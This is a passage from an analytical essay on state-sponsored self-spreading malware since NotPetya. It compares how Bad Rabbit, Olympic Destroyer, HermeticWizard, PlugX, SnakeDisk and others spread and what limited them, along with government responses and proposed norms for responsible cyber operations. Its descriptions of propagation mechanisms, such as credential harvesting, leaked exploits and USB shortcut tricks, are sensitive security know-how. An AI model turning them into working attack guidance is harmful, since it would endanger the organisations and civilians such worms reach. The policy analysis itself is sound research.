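| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for up to 13 more hours, with no kill switch and no patched machines | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nobody unplugs anything |
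| The whole world loses the share of GDP that Ukraine's minister claimed | $408 billion | Nobody can check the minister's figure |
| The worm destroys 5 percent of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Counts only replacement, not lost business |
| The insurer Lloyd's models a ransomware worm that arrives by email | $85 billion to $193 billion | Parts of the calculation are unpublished, and the worm is less infectious than WannaCry |

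Without its local-network rule, NotPetya might have caused damage estimated at near $100 billion. This figure is below the largest results because owners would have disconnected machines as the news spread, and because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers has usually stopped work already, so losing the rest adds less. The estimate is a guess, but even a conservative reading suggests the rule was important, and it may have prevented more damage than the attack caused. Whatever the motive, the rule is the only restraint clearly present in either worm's code.

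### What governments condemned

In February 2018 Britain, the United States and others blamed the Russian military for NotPetya within days of one another. Lord Ahmad, the British minister, described a "reckless release" and disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty. Meyer's *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018) reports that the White House press secretary called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and the most costly cyberattack in history, and tied it to the Kremlin's campaign to destabilise Ukraine. The Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* described grave risks to the global economy, government services and people's safety.

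Canada, New Zealand, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Ukraine also blamed Russia, and Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support. Some of these countries had suffered little, so their protest is better evidence of a norm than Ukraine's. But nearly all of them were allies or close partners of the United States, and several border Russia. India and Argentina do not appear among the accusers, though a port in Mumbai had to halt operations and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* (2017) lists Argentina among the victim countries. They may have been indifferent, doubted the evidence, or wanted to stay out of a quarrel with Moscow.

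Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya. It pointed out after the attack that Russian computers were infected too, and in 2018 the Kremlin's spokesman called the accusations groundless and part of a "Russophobic campaign". A flat denial gives little indication of whether Moscow accepts any rule against attacks like this.

The penalties for NotPetya came slowly. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018, including some on Russian organisations it believed had helped the hackers. The European Union sanctioned members of Sandworm in 2020, the result of its first coordinated diplomatic response to a cyber operation. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. North Korea was punished less for WannaCry. Asked about consequences, Bossert said that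 the president had already used almost every lever short of starving North Korea's people, though the United States later indicted three North Koreans. Russia has released no comparable worm since 2017, but it has had reasons other than these penalties not to.

Governments could have objected that the weapon copied itself, that its makers could not control it, or that it did so much damage. In their statements, none of them condemned self-spreading as such. The United States was poorly placed to do so because it had reportedly helped create Stuxnet, which was also a self-spreading worm.

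Their language is mostly about control. "Reckless" and "indiscriminate" describe how someone released a weapon, and Bossert had similarly called WannaCry "careless and reckless". Damage is the other constant theme, and by 2020 American officials had combined the two into a complaint about proportion. Vumetric's *US indicts Russian GRU 'Sandworm' hackers for NotPetya, worldwide attacks* (2020) quotes one accusing Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage to pursue small tactical advantages". With only these two worms to go on, it's hard to separate objections to the loss of control from objections to the damage, because both worms ran out of control and were expensive.

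Before NotPetya, Sandworm had wiped computers at a Ukrainian broadcaster, shut down the payment system of the country's treasury, and caused two blackouts. These attacks were deliberate, hit civilians and stayed inside Ukraine. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, NotPetya was the first Sandworm operation that led any government to blame the group publicly. Part of the difference may be that investigators needed time to build a case. Even so, the pattern is some evidence that harm to their own economies moved other governments much more than the sabotage of Ukraine's did.

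The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya were also reluctant to say which rule it had broken. Only Estonia, and later the European Union, referred directly to international law. Scholars debated whether NotPetya amounted to a use of force under the UN Charter, but no government claimed that it did. A related question reached court because the insurers of Merck and the food company Mondelēz refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded "warlike action" by a government. Mondelēz settled, but in Merck's case a court ruled in 2021 that the exclusion covered only traditional forms of warfare, and the insurers appealed.

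## Destructive state malware since 2017

Halstead and Righetti write that Russia has not deployed worms since NotPetya, and that they know of no other state that has. For the claim about Russia, they cite a page by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

Bateman (2022) made a narrower claim on that page of *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, writing that nobody had detected "similar 'wormable' malware" since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. This covers less than ten months of war, while the later version of the claim covers almost nine years. "Similar" means similar to NotPetya, so a worm that stayed inside one company would not contradict Bateman's claim.

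The GRU appears to have released at least three self-spreading programs after NotPetya. None spread nearly as far, because each moved mainly inside the networks where its operators or an unwitting user had started it.

Forecasts depend on which worms are counted. To estimate how often the most capable states would launch a data-damaging worm, Halstead and Righetti start from one case, NotPetya, in 26 years, or about 4 percent a year. That count is fair for worms meant to do harm on the scale of a country, but too low for all state worms that destroy or lock data.

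### Bad Rabbit

On 24 October 2017, four months after NotPetya, visitors to some websites, mostly news sites, saw a prompt to update Flash, then a common browser add-on. The supposed update was Bad Rabbit, which encrypted a computer's files and disk and demanded a ransom. Cisco's threat research group found that a user had to run the file and grant it administrator rights (Cisco Talos, 2017). Bad Rabbit used no exploit to enter the first machine.

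After that, it copied itself to other computers in the same organisation without human help. It tried a built-in list of weak passwords, pulled others out of memory with a tool much like Mimikatz, and used EternalRomance, another of the leaked NSA exploits. The patch that stopped EternalBlue also fixed the flaw that EternalRomance exploited.

The first analyses leave some doubt about how strictly the code limited its spread. Talos reports that Bad Rabbit looked for neighbouring machines exactly as NotPetya did. Kaspersky's *Bad Rabbit ransomware* (2017) mentions code that seemed able to guess passwords on Windows machines at more or less random addresses. If Kaspersky read the code correctly, Bad Rabbit could in principle have reached computers outside its victims' networks, and the outbreak stayed small partly because guessing from a short list of passwords seldom works.

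Kaspersky counted almost 200 targets, most of them in Russia, with fewer in Ukraine, Turkey and Germany. Because the company is Russian and counted from its own customers' software, the figure probably overstates Russia's share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bad Rabbit* also lists victims in Bulgaria and Japan, and describes disruption to the Kyiv metro's payment network and delayed flights at Odessa's airport. The server that distributed the fake update went offline after about six hours.

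Bad Rabbit was also less destructive than NotPetya. Kaspersky's analysts captured the password from a test machine and entered it after the reboot, and the machine started normally. So the attackers could have sold working keys, which NotPetya's makers could not. Bad Rabbit also left Windows' backup copies in place, and some victims could recover files from those.

The attribution of Bad Rabbit is less certain than that of the other programs discussed here. Talos was highly confident that Bad Rabbit and NotPetya shared a codebase, but had only low confidence that the same people wrote both. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018) reported that Britain's cyber security centre judged the GRU "almost certainly responsible". Computing's *UK blames Russia's GRU for cyber attacks targeting Georgia* reported that the centre attributed Bad Rabbit to the same unit that had released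 NotPetya. But the U.S. Department of Justice did not list Bad Rabbit among the attacks behind its 2020 indictment of GRU officers.

Four months after NotPetya had infected Rosneft and Gazprom, a self-spreading program planted on Russian websites disrupted Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets. Britain attributed the attack to the GRU, and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the agency was "even prepared to damage Russian companies and Russian citizens". If Britain is right, the case is evidence against the view that Moscow learned caution from its own losses.

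### Olympic Destroyer

The Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a government-backed doping programme. Shortly before the ceremony the organisers' display monitors went dark, the Wi-Fi failed, and visitors could not print their tickets.

The cause was Olympic Destroyer, whose main component was a worm. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how it worked. On each machine, the worm collected passwords from the browser and from Windows. It added them to the passwords it already carried, built a new copy of itself containing the full set, and sent that copy to other computers on the local network using PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft administration tool. Meanwhile, a wiper spent an hour destroying files on shared drives, then cleared the logs, disabled recovery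 and every Windows service, and restarted the machine.

Microsoft at first reported signs of EternalRomance in the worm, then withdrew the claim. Without an exploit, the worm could spread only where its stolen passwords worked, which usually means one organisation and perhaps its contractors. This limit came from the way the worm spread, so its makers did not have to write a rule to impose it. They did write a check that stopped it from infecting the same machine repeatedly, but that would have done little to protect bystanders.

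The operators also chose where to release the worm. They had entered one hotel's network by 6 February and moved through it by hand for days, apparently looking for a good place to start it, and chose the server that ran the ski lifts and gates. Each copy carried the usernames and passwords gathered along its route, so Kaspersky could trace the infections back to at least three starting points: the hotels, the network of the Games' website, and Atos, a French company that provided the Games' computer services.

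Only the last stage of the operation ran automatically, and its operators were not trying to confine it to a single building. They checked for servers that were attached to several networks or had private links to others. Kaspersky interprets this as a search for routes into systems connected with the Olympic Committee, and it considered collateral damage inevitable with this design. One sample came from Austria and contained the name of a machine that belonged either to Atos or, possibly, to the Austrian part of the EU's system for checking VAT numbers. Earlier phishing emails had gone further astray, to a wood company in Slovakia and a finance company in Laos, apparently because the attackers had collected every address ending in the same letters as two Korean companies' domains.

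The Department of Justice says the malware disrupted thousands of computers in all. That is far fewer than NotPetya did, but South Korea was not at war with Russia, and ski hotels are clearly civilian.

Olympic Destroyer took time to attribute because someone had planted false evidence in it. Kaspersky found a hidden fingerprint in the wiper that perfectly matched the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but then found that the fingerprint did not fit the surrounding code and had been forged. Other researchers had meanwhile pointed to China and to Russia. The 2020 indictment accuses two GRU officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing components of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. No court has tried them. If the accusation is true, the two worms are about as good a comparison as this subject allows, because the same programmers worked on both less than eight months apart.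 NotPetya spread using an exploit and stolen passwords, while Olympic Destroyer used stolen passwords without the exploit.

They may have left out the leaked NSA exploit because NotPetya had spread too far. But by February 2018 computer owners had also had eleven months to install Microsoft's patch, and using the exploit would have attracted attention and spoiled the attempt to blame North Korea. The code is consistent with all of these explanations.

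### The wipers of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments expected far worse cyberattacks than followed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency worried that malware like NotPetya and WannaCry would spread quickly through companies and infrastructure worldwide.

Bateman thinks Russia's opening salvo against Ukraine may have been the largest set of destructive cyberattacks ever launched. By late June 2022, Russia had hit roughly fifty Ukrainian organisations. Microsoft attributed all the destructive attacks that supported the war to groups associated with the GRU. But the attacks did little visible damage outside the organisations they hit, and their number dropped sharply after the first weeks.

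At least one of these attacks involved a worm. On 23 February, the day before the invasion, a wiper called HermeticWiper erased hundreds of computers in Ukraine. ESET found a companion program, which it named HermeticWizard, built to spread the wiper from machine to machine. It listed the addresses already stored on the infected computer, discarded any that were not local, and tried to copy itself to the rest through Windows file sharing and remote administration, using a short built-in list of user names and passwords.

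HermeticWizard discarded addresses outside the local network, which is the clearest spread limit in any Russian worm since NotPetya. NotPetya also had a rule limiting its spread, but it still crossed borders over private links between offices. HermeticWizard's rule does not fully prevent this, because offices joined by such links often use addresses that look local. But the worm had no exploit and only a few guessed passwords, so it was unlikely to get far over those links.

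Symantec detected HermeticWiper outside Ukraine, at contractors in Latvia and Lithuania that worked for the Ukrainian government. Those infections look more like the result of separate break-ins, or of access the attackers already had, than of a worm that spread out of control.

Adam Flatley, a former director of operations at the NSA who now works for a security company, claims more generally in SecurityInfoWatch's *Russia-Ukraine war, and the fears of NotPetya-style attacks* that the wipers used in Ukraine typically stopped after "one hop", meaning that a copy could infect one more machine but the new copy could not spread further. Such a limit would be strict and deliberate, but Flatley names no program and shows no code, and ESET's account of HermeticWizard describes a filter on addresses, not a cap on hops. Flatley also thinks such limits are abnormal for Russia in peacetime, which overlooks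 Olympic Destroyer, whose spread was already limited four years before the invasion.

### Viasat: spillover without a worm

The 2022 attack that did the most harm outside Ukraine did not copy itself. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, the GRU disabled thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat, the intruders entered the part of the network used to manage the modems and sent commands from there that overwrote the modems' memory.

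The same network served customers across Europe, and tens of thousands of them lost their connections. In Germany, the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The turbines kept producing power, but technicians had to replace modems at sites across the country. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia that May.

It is still unclear whether the attack helped Russia. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later agreed with a spokeswoman who said there was no information that the attack had worsened military communications. Bateman cites one expert who called it perhaps the most strategically significant cyber operation ever carried out in wartime and another who saw no military advantage in it.

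In *What the Russian Invasion Reveals About the Future of Cyber Warfare* (Bateman, Beecroft and Wilde, 2022), Nick Beecroft calls the disruption elsewhere in Europe "apparently unintended". But it was not hard to foresee, because anyone who knew the network well enough to command its modems could have learned that many were outside Ukraine. As with NotPetya, the attackers probably did not want the foreign damage but accepted the risk of it.

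The case also shows that a rule against worms would not cover many destructive attacks. An attacker who controls the one system that manages many machines can break them all at once without using anything that spreads. Viasat's list of customers limited the damage, much as Maersk's internal connections had limited NotPetya's damage there.

### Poland and Iran, 2025 and 2026

Russia held back from significant destructive attacks on Ukraine's Western allies until October 2022, when the GRU used ransomware against transport and logistics companies, two in Ukraine and one in Poland. Beecroft suggested this might be an experiment in achieving limited, targeted effects against countries that supported Ukraine.

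A bigger attack on Poland followed on 29 December 2025. Intruders struck about thirty wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. At the farms, they damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator and tried to erase computers with wipers. The farms lost remote contact but kept generating power, and security software at the power plant blocked the wiper. Poland's national computer emergency team found no aim except destruction. It linked the servers behind the attack to a group that other governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm.

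Under either attribution, the attackers did not use a worm. They entered one site after another through poorly protected internet-facing devices, and at the heating plant they tried to distribute the wiper through the plant's own system for administering Windows computers. This method is slow and reaches only the targets that the attackers choose. The attack also means that by 2025 people working for Russia were prepared to risk cutting off heat in a NATO country in midwinter.

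The conflicts involving Iran look similar. During its war with Israel in June 2025, a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many researchers link to Israel, claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also took about $90 million from Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange, and sent the money to addresses nobody can open. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the American medical equipment maker Stryker suffered a worldwide outage. Handala, a group that the US government ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed the attack. The intruders reportedly wiped staff devices using the company's own service for managing them. As with Viasat, a central tool let the attackers reach everything the company managed, and nothing beyond it, without a worm.

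A self-spreading wiper did appear in that conflict, but researchers attributed it to criminals. TeamPCP, a group that steals data for money, released a worm called CanisterWorm that spread through badly secured cloud systems. In March 2026 the security company Aikido found a new component that checked a machine's time zone and language and wiped the machine if these settings pointed to Iran. It is unclear whether it destroyed anything. NotPetya had no such check, and the fact that a criminal group added one in passing suggests that such checks were never too hard to write.

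### The record and the reasons offered for it

| Operation | How it spread | What limited it | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Rabbit, October 2017 | Fake update, then passwords and a leaked exploit inside networks | A user had to start it; its server went offline after about six hours | Victims in Russia itself, Turkey, Germany, Bulgaria and Japan |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | Stolen passwords inside networks | It could go only where the passwords worked | Atos in France, and possibly an Austrian government system |
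| HermeticWizard, February 2022 | Guessed passwords inside local networks | It discarded addresses that were not local | None known from the worm; the wiper it carried also hit Latvia and Lithuania |
| Viasat, February 2022 | No self-copying; commands from the management network | Only this network's modems | Tens of thousands of customers across Europe, and 5,800 German wind turbines |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No self-copying; separate break-ins | The attackers' choice of sites | None known |
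| Stryker, March 2026 | No self-copying; the company's own management service | Only devices the company managed | Staff worldwide |

CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) found no consensus among experts on why Russia's cyberattacks during the war did so little, and noted that some experts were measuring Russian activity while others were measuring its strategic effect. The narrower question here is why none of these operations spread as NotPetya had.

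Flatley attributes the restraint to fear of NATO, whose members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A worm that escaped into Poland or Germany might have drawn the alliance into the war. Beecroft gives a similar account. This fits 2022 well, when Russia attacked Ukraine with little inhibition and mostly left stronger countries alone. But if they are right, Russia must have feared damage it could not keep small, rather than any destructive act on NATO soil, given the attacks in Poland in 2022 and 2025. The explanation also fits 2018 less well, because Olympic Destroyer's makers had no such war to worry about.

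Halstead and Righetti suggest that the significant damage Russia suffered from NotPetya may partly explain why it has released no comparable worm. This explanation is weaker because Bad Rabbit appeared about four months after NotPetya, unless Britain was wrong to attribute it to Russia or Russia took longer than that to learn from its losses.

Beecroft puts more weight on control, because NotPetya apparently escaped its operators, the effects of the Viasat attack crossed borders, and the Kremlin may not trust its agencies to produce carefully measured results. The later worms, which spread by password, fit this explanation. But Russia might also have relied on passwords because it had no exploit as good as EternalBlue or was saving one for spying, and Halstead and Righetti allow for both. By 2022 the leaked NSA tools had been public for five years.

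Bateman rejects restraint as an important factor. Russian forces were bombing power stations and killing civilians, so hackers who spared Ukraine's computers would have been working against their own side's strategy. If Russia had held back at first and then changed its mind, its cyberattacks should have grown, but they peaked around the invasion and fell afterwards. Bateman points instead to a shortage of hackers and new tools and to strong Ukrainian defences, and doubts that the attacks were of much military use. In the first four months of the invasion, Russia launched 3,654 missile strikes and about fifty destructive cyberattacks. One of the cyberattacks hit a local government agency in the city of Dnipro on the day of a missile strike in March. At most, in Bateman's reading, it delayed the emergency response and contributed to one death, in support of a ground assault that never happened.

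This argument is persuasive about Ukraine, but it does not resolve the question of worms. Bateman examines only two kinds of restraint, sparing Ukrainian networks for Russia's own use and sparing infrastructure for a later occupation. Neither concerns damage to other countries, which is Beecroft's subject, so Bateman and Beecroft can both be right.

A shortage of hackers also makes it harder to explain why Russia did not release another worm like NotPetya, since a worm can attack thousands of machines with no more staff than it takes to attack one. If Russia could not keep up the pace of attacks by hand and had no wish to spare Ukraine, it had a strong reason to release one. Either it was unable to, or something outside Ukraine deterred it.

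Better defences may be part of the answer. Bateman points out that Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging attacks between 2015 and 2017 but none as serious from 2018 until the invasion, although fighting continued in the east. Bateman thinks years of investment in security plausibly made the difference. During the war, Microsoft's software recognised attack patterns and blocked some previously unseen malware. A worm released into those networks might not have spread far even if Moscow had not chosen to limit it.

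A norm is the least supported explanation. Russia used self-spreading wipers against South Korean hotels and Ukrainian offices, and nothing it has done suggests that it considers such programs wrong in themselves. We cannot tell from the wiper attacks whether fear or lack of ability is the better explanation, because they do not show what other tools Russia had. Evidence that Russia was spying with an exploit as good as EternalBlue in the same months would be much more useful, since it would mean that Russia had the means for a larger worm and chose to use them quietly.

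## Spying and access campaigns that spread widely

Destructive worms have been rare since 2017, but self-spreading programs have not, because spies kept using them. Spies have also found other ways to get into thousands of networks at once. These campaigns are useful evidence because they show which tools a government had when it wasn't destroying anything. Other governments' reactions are useful too, because a government that objects to a spying worm must be objecting to something other than damage to computers.

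### Worms on USB sticks

PlugX is a program that lets an operator control someone else's computer remotely. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008, and many Chinese spying groups have used it since. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda made a version that could spread by USB stick. Court documents cited in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* allege that the Chinese government paid the group to develop its version.

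The PlugX worm hides a USB stick's files in a folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. Anyone who clicks on the shortcut sees the files as usual, while PlugX copies itself to the computer and contacts a server for commands. It then checks every 30 seconds for another stick to infect, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. It also copies certain files from the computer into a hidden folder on the stick, so it can carry documents out of computers with no internet connection.

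In September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia noticed that one of the worm's four known control servers had gone silent. They acquired its internet address for seven dollars, and infected machines began sending them about a thousand requests a second. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports more than 2.5 million unique addresses in over 170 countries within six months, and between 90,000 and 100,000 on any one day. The six-month total probably overstates the number of infected computers because many connections change address, while the daily count may be too low because all the computers in an office can share one address. Other variants were also circulating. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) describes outbreaks of one in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

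Aimé and Meslay could not determine the worm's purpose. They wondered whether it helped protect Chinese investments in ports and railways, but cautioned that China invests everywhere and that the worm had been spreading for years. They describe no mechanism for checking targets, limiting the number of copies or making the worm expire. Sekoia explains the silent server by saying that the worm had spread too far for its operators to manage, so they probably abandoned it.

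An abandoned worm of this kind keeps copying itself and accepting commands. PlugX had little protection against commands from outsiders. Part of the key that encrypted its messages was fixed in the program, where any analyst could read it, and the server supplied the rest. Whoever held the server's address could run any program on the machines that contacted it, and a criminal could have bought the address as cheaply as Sekoia did.

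PlugX also included a command to delete itself, which a single reply from the server could trigger. The command cleaned the computer but left the USB stick infected. A second method could also clean sticks that were plugged in at the time, but it required rearranging files on strangers' devices. Sekoia left the choice to each country. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing the worm remotely, and ten went ahead, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie. They sent cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses. The FBI, working under American warrants from August 2024 to January 2025, deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. These counts may overlap, but even their sum is only about a tenth of the addresses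 that Sekoia saw in a day, so many infections probably remained.

A US attorney said the "wide-ranging hack and long-term infection" of computers, many of them in homes, showed the recklessness of China's hackers. The officials quoted by the US Department of Justice objected to how many computers PlugX had infected and for how long, but none mentioned that it copied itself. The department announced no sanctions alongside the cleanup.

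Russia has a comparable worm. Check Point Research's *Malware Spotlight* (2023) describes LitterDrifter, which belongs to a group called Gamaredon. Ukraine's security service says the group's members are FSB officers. LitterDrifter copies itself to USB drives next to shortcuts with tempting names, such as "compromising_evidence". Gamaredon spies almost exclusively on Ukraine, yet Check Point found signs of infection in the United States, Vietnam, Chile, Poland, Germany and Hong Kong. These signs are fairly weak because they include samples that people uploaded to a public virus-scanning service, which don't prove an infection.

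Check Point found that most of LitterDrifter's targets never received any further malware. Gamaredon, the worm's operator, apparently let it spread and then chose whom to spy on. Like Stuxnet's payload check, this limits the harm but not the spread, but Gamaredon can choose new targets at any time, whereas Stuxnet's makers fixed their limit in the code. Gamaredon also protected its servers better than Mustang Panda did. It usually switched to a new address several times a day, so a stranger who acquired an old one would have gained little.

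SnakeDisk, which IBM researchers discovered in August 2025, spreads by USB stick and installs a back door called Yokai, through which operators can send commands. IBM attributes it to Mustang Panda, the group behind the PlugX worm. ThaiCERT's *Mustang Panda Deploys SnakeDisk Malware to Target Thai IPs* (2025) describes it as running only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand, which limits where it spreads.

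Mühr and Chung (2025) explain in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* that SnakeDisk uses a public website to look up which country the computer's IP address belongs to, and stops if it is not Thailand. This check runs before SnakeDisk looks for USB drives, so on an ordinary computer in Norway it would neither install the back door nor infect another drive. Stuxnet had no such country restriction.

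But if SnakeDisk cannot reach the website, it runs as though the computer were in Thailand. Mühr and Chung suspect the group wanted to get into government systems with no internet connection. Those systems could never pass an online check, so the exception may be deliberate. The exception also means an infected USB stick could start a new chain of infections on an isolated computer in any country.

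The limit may not mean that Mustang Panda learned from PlugX, because the group has several branches and different people may have written the two worms. The limit also suits a spy with a narrow interest. In July, Thailand had fought Cambodia, which China has long supported, along their shared border, and infections in Chile would not have provided intelligence about that conflict.

### SolarWinds and Exchange Server

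Spies can enter thousands of networks without using a worm. The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, software that many organisations use to monitor their own systems. Hackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO. They hid a back door in an Orion update. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

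The hackers worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and exploited only a small subset of those customers. Nine were US federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The hackers deliberately disabled almost all the other back doors without using them, according to Adams, Aitel and colleagues' *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021).

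This comes close to the evidence that is missing for Russia's worms. In 2020 Russia's SVR had access that would have let it "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems, according to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). It chose to spy on a few and switched off its access to most of the rest. The SVR is a different agency from the GRU, which released NotPetya, and the GRU may not have had comparable access. But at least one part of the Russian state could have caused very wide disruption and found spying a better use of its access.

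The second campaign came to light while Washington was still dealing with SolarWinds. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had been using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, software that organisations use to run their own email. The flaws let an intruder take over a server from the internet and install a web shell, a hidden page that accepts commands. According to Interface, the hackers began planting web shells indiscriminately on vulnerable servers after defenders first detected the intrusions. Adams and colleagues write that these web shells had easily guessed passwords, so criminals could use them too. Microsoft's patches closed the flaws but did not remove web shells that were already installed.

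Estimates of the reach vary widely. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) reports that the hackers compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks before the patches came out. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* puts the total at more than 100,000 servers, and the Government of Canada's *Statement on China’s cyber campaigns* (2021) gives ministers' estimate of 400,000 "affected" servers. The largest figure may include servers that were exposed but never broken into.

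The hackers probably stopped being selective for a practical reason. Spies who expect a flaw to be patched soon have reason to break into everything first and decide later what is worth reading. The same motive can lead to patient spying or a reckless scramble, depending on how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

The Exchange flaws also come close to Halstead and Righetti's idea of an elite exploit. A skilled programmer could presumably have built a worm around them, though it would have reached fewer machines than WannaCry because the world has far fewer mail servers than Windows computers. A worm would have added little for spying, since the hackers could already find vulnerable servers by scanning the internet. So China seems to have released no worm in 2021 because it had no use for one, rather than because it lacked the skill.

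### Sanctions for one, statements for the other

The United States formally blamed the SVR for SolarWinds on 15 April 2021. It expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission, restricted American banks' dealings in Russian government debt, and sanctioned six technology companies that supported Russian intelligence. The European Union declared its solidarity (cited in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The 19th of July*, 2021). The American measures were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election, among other things, so outsiders cannot tell how much SolarWinds alone would have prompted.

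The government's first response to the Exchange hack was practical. In April the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove web shells from victims' servers so that criminals could not use them for ransomware. On 19 July the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and the EU, Britain and NATO joined in criticising China. The White House also accused the ministry of using contract hackers who ran extortion schemes for their own profit. The charges it announced that day against four of the ministry's hackers concerned a separate campaign, and it announced no sanctions. The Nation Thailand's report linked the allies' caution to their deep business ties with China. China called the accusations groundless.

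SolarWinds, the more careful operation, drew the heavier penalty. The victims may have mattered more than the method, since the Russians had broken into the State Department and the Treasury, while many Exchange victims were small businesses and local governments. The Silverado Policy Accelerator's *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Hacks?* (2021) summarises a March 2021 article by Dmitri Alperovitch and Ian Ward, which argued that the difference in execution should shape the American response, but the sanctions do not suggest that it did.

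Official statements reflected the difference in method more closely. Canada called the exploitation of Exchange "unprecedented and indiscriminate". The EU complained that it had given access to a significant number of other hackers, in a declaration reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021). Both objected to how the hackers worked. On SolarWinds, the White House objected to the scale of the compromise and to the unusually high cost of dealing with it, most of which fell on private companies. Even a well-run operation imposes such costs. Customers with the tainted update had to investigate because they could not just trust that the Russians had switched off its back door.

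### Six criteria for responsible offence

Adams, Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work regard SolarWinds as somewhat responsible hacking, similar to what the United States does itself, and Exchange as an example of how careless spying causes damage and instability. They doubt that broad political norms work. A rule against all "supply chain hacks", meaning intrusions through a supplier such as SolarWinds, would be technically ambiguous. Russia and China would also have no reason to give up so useful a method unless they expected the United States to do the same, though they would lose much less by giving up carelessness.

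The authors therefore proposed six criteria. The right-hand column below applies them to cases, some of which were unknown when they wrote.

| Criterion | What it asks of operators | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Test tools before use | Try exploits and malware on replica networks, since they can crash machines or have flaws of their own | PlugX, whose weak encryption let outsiders take control |
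| Avoid indiscriminate targeting | Choose targets and assess the risk to others beforehand | Exchange web shells on any vulnerable server |
| Respect forbidden targets throughout | Keep off hospitals and the like even as stepping stones | Russian hackers who worked through medical devices |
| Constrain automation | Give worms clear boundaries, a check of the target and a kill switch | PlugX, with no known limit on its spread |
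| Keep criminals out of back doors | Secure any access so that third parties cannot use it | Exchange web shells with easily guessed passwords |
| Supervise operations | Require political approval, quality control and logs that others can review | Contract hackers who extorted money for themselves |

Adams and colleagues accept a worm under their criteria if it has boundaries and its operator can stop it at any time. They think "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases. SnakeDisk is better than PlugX by that standard, though SnakeDisk's exception for offline computers leaves a gap in its boundary.

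The demand for a kill switch that always works is hard to meet. No signal can reach a copy on an offline machine, as with Stuxnet. PlugX had a working command to delete itself, but its operators abandoned the worm instead of using the command on every machine. Sekoia could use the command only because the worm accepted instructions from whoever held the address. Better protection would have kept out criminals, as the fifth criterion requires, but also the people who cleaned up the worm. The criteria are compatible only if the operator stays in control and is willing to act.

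It is unclear whether states would adopt such rules. The authors argue that careless operations can provoke escalation, because a victim may mistake an accident for an attack, and that this gives even hostile governments a reason to be careful. They also think that defenders can document carelessness, such as a weak password, which would make breaches of the rules easier to prove than motives. But they concede that their ideas would not curb blatantly dangerous behaviour in the near term, and that governments which shelter criminals may see no shared interest in limiting damage.

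Mazarr and colleagues found that effective norms in other fields tend to be simple, emotive and concerned with danger to innocent people. A rule against leaving guessable passwords in web shells has none of these qualities. The rule is so far only a proposal, but it could still become a professional standard among the agencies that do this work, and Finnemore and Hollis recognise professional standards as one basis for a norm. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, observed that the US and the EU might agree that the Exchange attack was irresponsible, but that states had no commonly accepted framework for judging such attacks.

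### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

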